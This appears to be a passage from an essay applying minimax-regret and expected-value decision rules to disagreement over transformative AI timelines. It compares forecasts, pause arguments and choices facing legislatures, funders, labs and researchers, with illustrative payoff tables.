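The best defence of regret-based rules is that a group may have to choose together without agreeing on the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work the 2003 RAND study draws on, recommended minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities, when everyone is confident that some plan's largest loss will be acceptably small. The study illustrates how hard it is to know whom to believe with an example from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating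 by electric transmissions, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work.

Suppose one legislator accepts Ord's forecast and another accepts Kokotajlo's from early 2026. If "soon" means by early 2031 and "midway" means between then and early 2037, Ord's forecast gives about a 20% chance of soon, 26% of midway and 54% of later. Kokotajlo's gives about 50%, 26% and 24%, though for a somewhat different threshold. The table shows each plan's expected value under both forecasts, and the most it could lose compared with the best plan for whichever forecast proves right.

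| Plan | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 30 | 60 | 26 |
| Prepare | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Wait | 56 | 32 | 28 |
| Half commit, half wait | 43 | 46 | 14 |

The half-and-half plan is both legislators' second choice, so each can accept it without conceding that the other has the better forecast.

A supporter of expected value would tell the legislators to average their forecasts. Ord says one could do a lot worse than mixing the views of three forecasters who disagree. But with an equal mix of these two forecasts, committing is worth 45 and waiting is worth 44. The legislators would then have to argue about how much weight each forecaster deserves, because waiting becomes better once Kokotajlo's weight falls below about 48%.

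Climate researchers have combined the two rules similarly. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 climate-economy models. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model, where probabilities are available, and uses minimax regret across the models, where there is no strong consensus on which is right. As its title indicates, this approach favoured faster emissions cuts, so a regret-based rule does not always lead to compromise or delay.

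People can apply the same method when they disagree about values. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), the planner doesn't know which climate model is right or how much to discount costs that fall on later generations. For each combination of climate model and discount rate, the planner finds the cheapest policy and works out how much more every other policy would cost. The planner then chooses the policy whose largest extra cost across all combinations is smallest. An AI regulator could similarly compare how plans do if only people now alive count and if future generations count too.

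Savage also listed problems with the rule. A view counts the same whether one person holds it or a thousand do, and people can change the result by lying about their probabilities. In the example, the legislator with the shorter timeline could claim an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive soon and a 10% chance for each of the other two possibilities. Committing would then have the smallest maximum loss, so she would get the plan she wanted.

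An individual with her own probabilities therefore has little reason to prefer minimax regret to expected value. A committee has more reason, provided its members have to defend their forecasts.

### Whether the dates matter at all

Some campaigners for a pause think people spend far too much time on timelines. In their view, the risk from AI has been unacceptable for years, and a pause is the right response whether AI progresses faster or slower than forecasters expect. They also think a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. They complain that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for hurried ones that achieve less.

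They are right that most changes in the forecasts shouldn't change what people do. In the first table, a government that raises its probability that transformative AI will arrive soon from 35% to 50% should commit at both probabilities. Anyone who works out in advance the probability at which their decision would change can ignore news that doesn't move their estimate past it. Ord also advises people who take long timelines seriously to spend less time following daily AI news.

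But a measure can do some good for every possible arrival date without being the best choice for any of them. Preparation yields 40 for every date in the table, and for each date some other plan yields more.

How much the arrival date matters in deciding whether to pause depends on how much harm the pause would prevent. Suppose a pause loses 2 units of value a year and has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It prevents harm only if it is still in force when transformative AI would otherwise have arrived.

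| Average harm a lasting pause would prevent | Worth starting now if AI would otherwise arrive within |
|---|---|
| 10 units | About 4 years |
| 100 units | About 24 years |
| 1,000 units | About 63 years |

In the last row, nearly every forecast in this debate leads to the same decision, but in the first row, Ord's median forecast and Kokotajlo's lead to different decisions, or come close to doing so. The campaigners can therefore largely ignore timelines because they think the danger is so great, while someone who thinks the danger is smaller has to take timelines into account.

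The campaigners also have to decide when a pause should start. Bostrom argues for pausing only when AGI is within reach, so his answer depends on how close it is. How close AGI is also affects what is politically possible. Ord told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that about 15 years earlier he had wondered whether there should be a moratorium on AI that improves itself. The idea was too far outside normal debate to gain support, because nobody could yet build such a system.

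The kind of pause that is possible also depends on how much time is left. If transformative AI is a year away, there is probably time only for an emergency order or an agreement among a few companies. If it is ten years away, governments could negotiate a treaty and researchers could develop a safer way of building AI. Ord thinks a safer method would make a delay easier to accept, because people could expect to get the technology's benefits later.

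The campaigners' view is therefore most convincing for cheap measures such as incident reporting, and for a pause if the risk is very high. It is much less convincing for deciding how fast to spend an endowment or whether to begin a five-year degree.

### The rules applied to four decision-makers

The legislature has the best reason to use robust decision making, because its members will not agree on a forecast and it represents people with different values. Although it can't partly enact a ban, it can pass reporting rules, fund inspectors and draft emergency powers now, and leave a licensing system for later. Xavier similarly recommends rules for public bodies that are robust across several plausible AI futures to 2030.

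Sarma and colleagues think security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. That is a reason to fund the inspectors first. The 2003 RAND study warns that people sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice, so the legislature should also set dates for whatever it postpones.

Unlike most decision-makers, a legislature can change how likely AI is to arrive early. If a law slows AI down, an emergency programme designed for early arrival may be of little use, and the law would look like a failure in a table that scores only the programme. The legislature should therefore compare how well society does under each plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy.

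A large funder can usually divide its money between scenarios and still follow expected value, because the first grants in an area tend to achieve more than later ones. It should look at what the whole field is funding rather than try to balance its own grants. A small donor can give everything to whichever scenario is more underfunded, because her gift barely changes the total for either one.

The funder might also pay for better forecasts. In the first table, knowing the date in advance would raise a government's expected value from 46 to 74, so a perfect forecast would be worth 28 units. A real forecast is worth less, and it is worth nothing if it arrives after the decision or wouldn't change it.

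The laboratory is in the best position to estimate the probabilities, but it might count only its own losses. It should use society's payoffs when a mistake could do irreversible harm. It also needs a limit on the probability of disaster. It can't use maximin, because almost any advanced training run has some conceivable disastrous outcome and maximin would rule them all out.

For ordinary safety work, the laboratory can divide its staff and computing power the way a funder divides its money. It can also stop a run within minutes, so it often needs to know only whether the current system is dangerous, not when transformative AI will arrive.

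The researcher usually can't divide her career, so she should compare the expected impact of the jobs she could get. A comment on Ord's essay, discussed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recommended that most people focus on short timelines. Ord agreed with most of the commenter's reasons, but thought they applied better to people already doing useful safety research than to, say, someone with a good chance of rising in government.

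Suppose she has a 50% chance of reaching a senior policy post by 2035, and the move does no good if she fails or transformative AI arrives first. Ord's forecast gives about a 40% chance that it arrives by then, so to justify the move, the post has to let her do at least 3.3 times as much good as her present job. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives about a 70% chance, which raises the minimum to 6.7 times.

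If her options are otherwise equally good, she should also consider what other researchers are doing. Suppose 80% of the field's work already prepares for early arrival. If the logarithmic formula holds and success is worth the same on either date, she should add to that work only if she thinks the chance of early arrival is above 80%. If an equal percentage increase in work does twice as much good when AI arrives early, the threshold drops to 67%.
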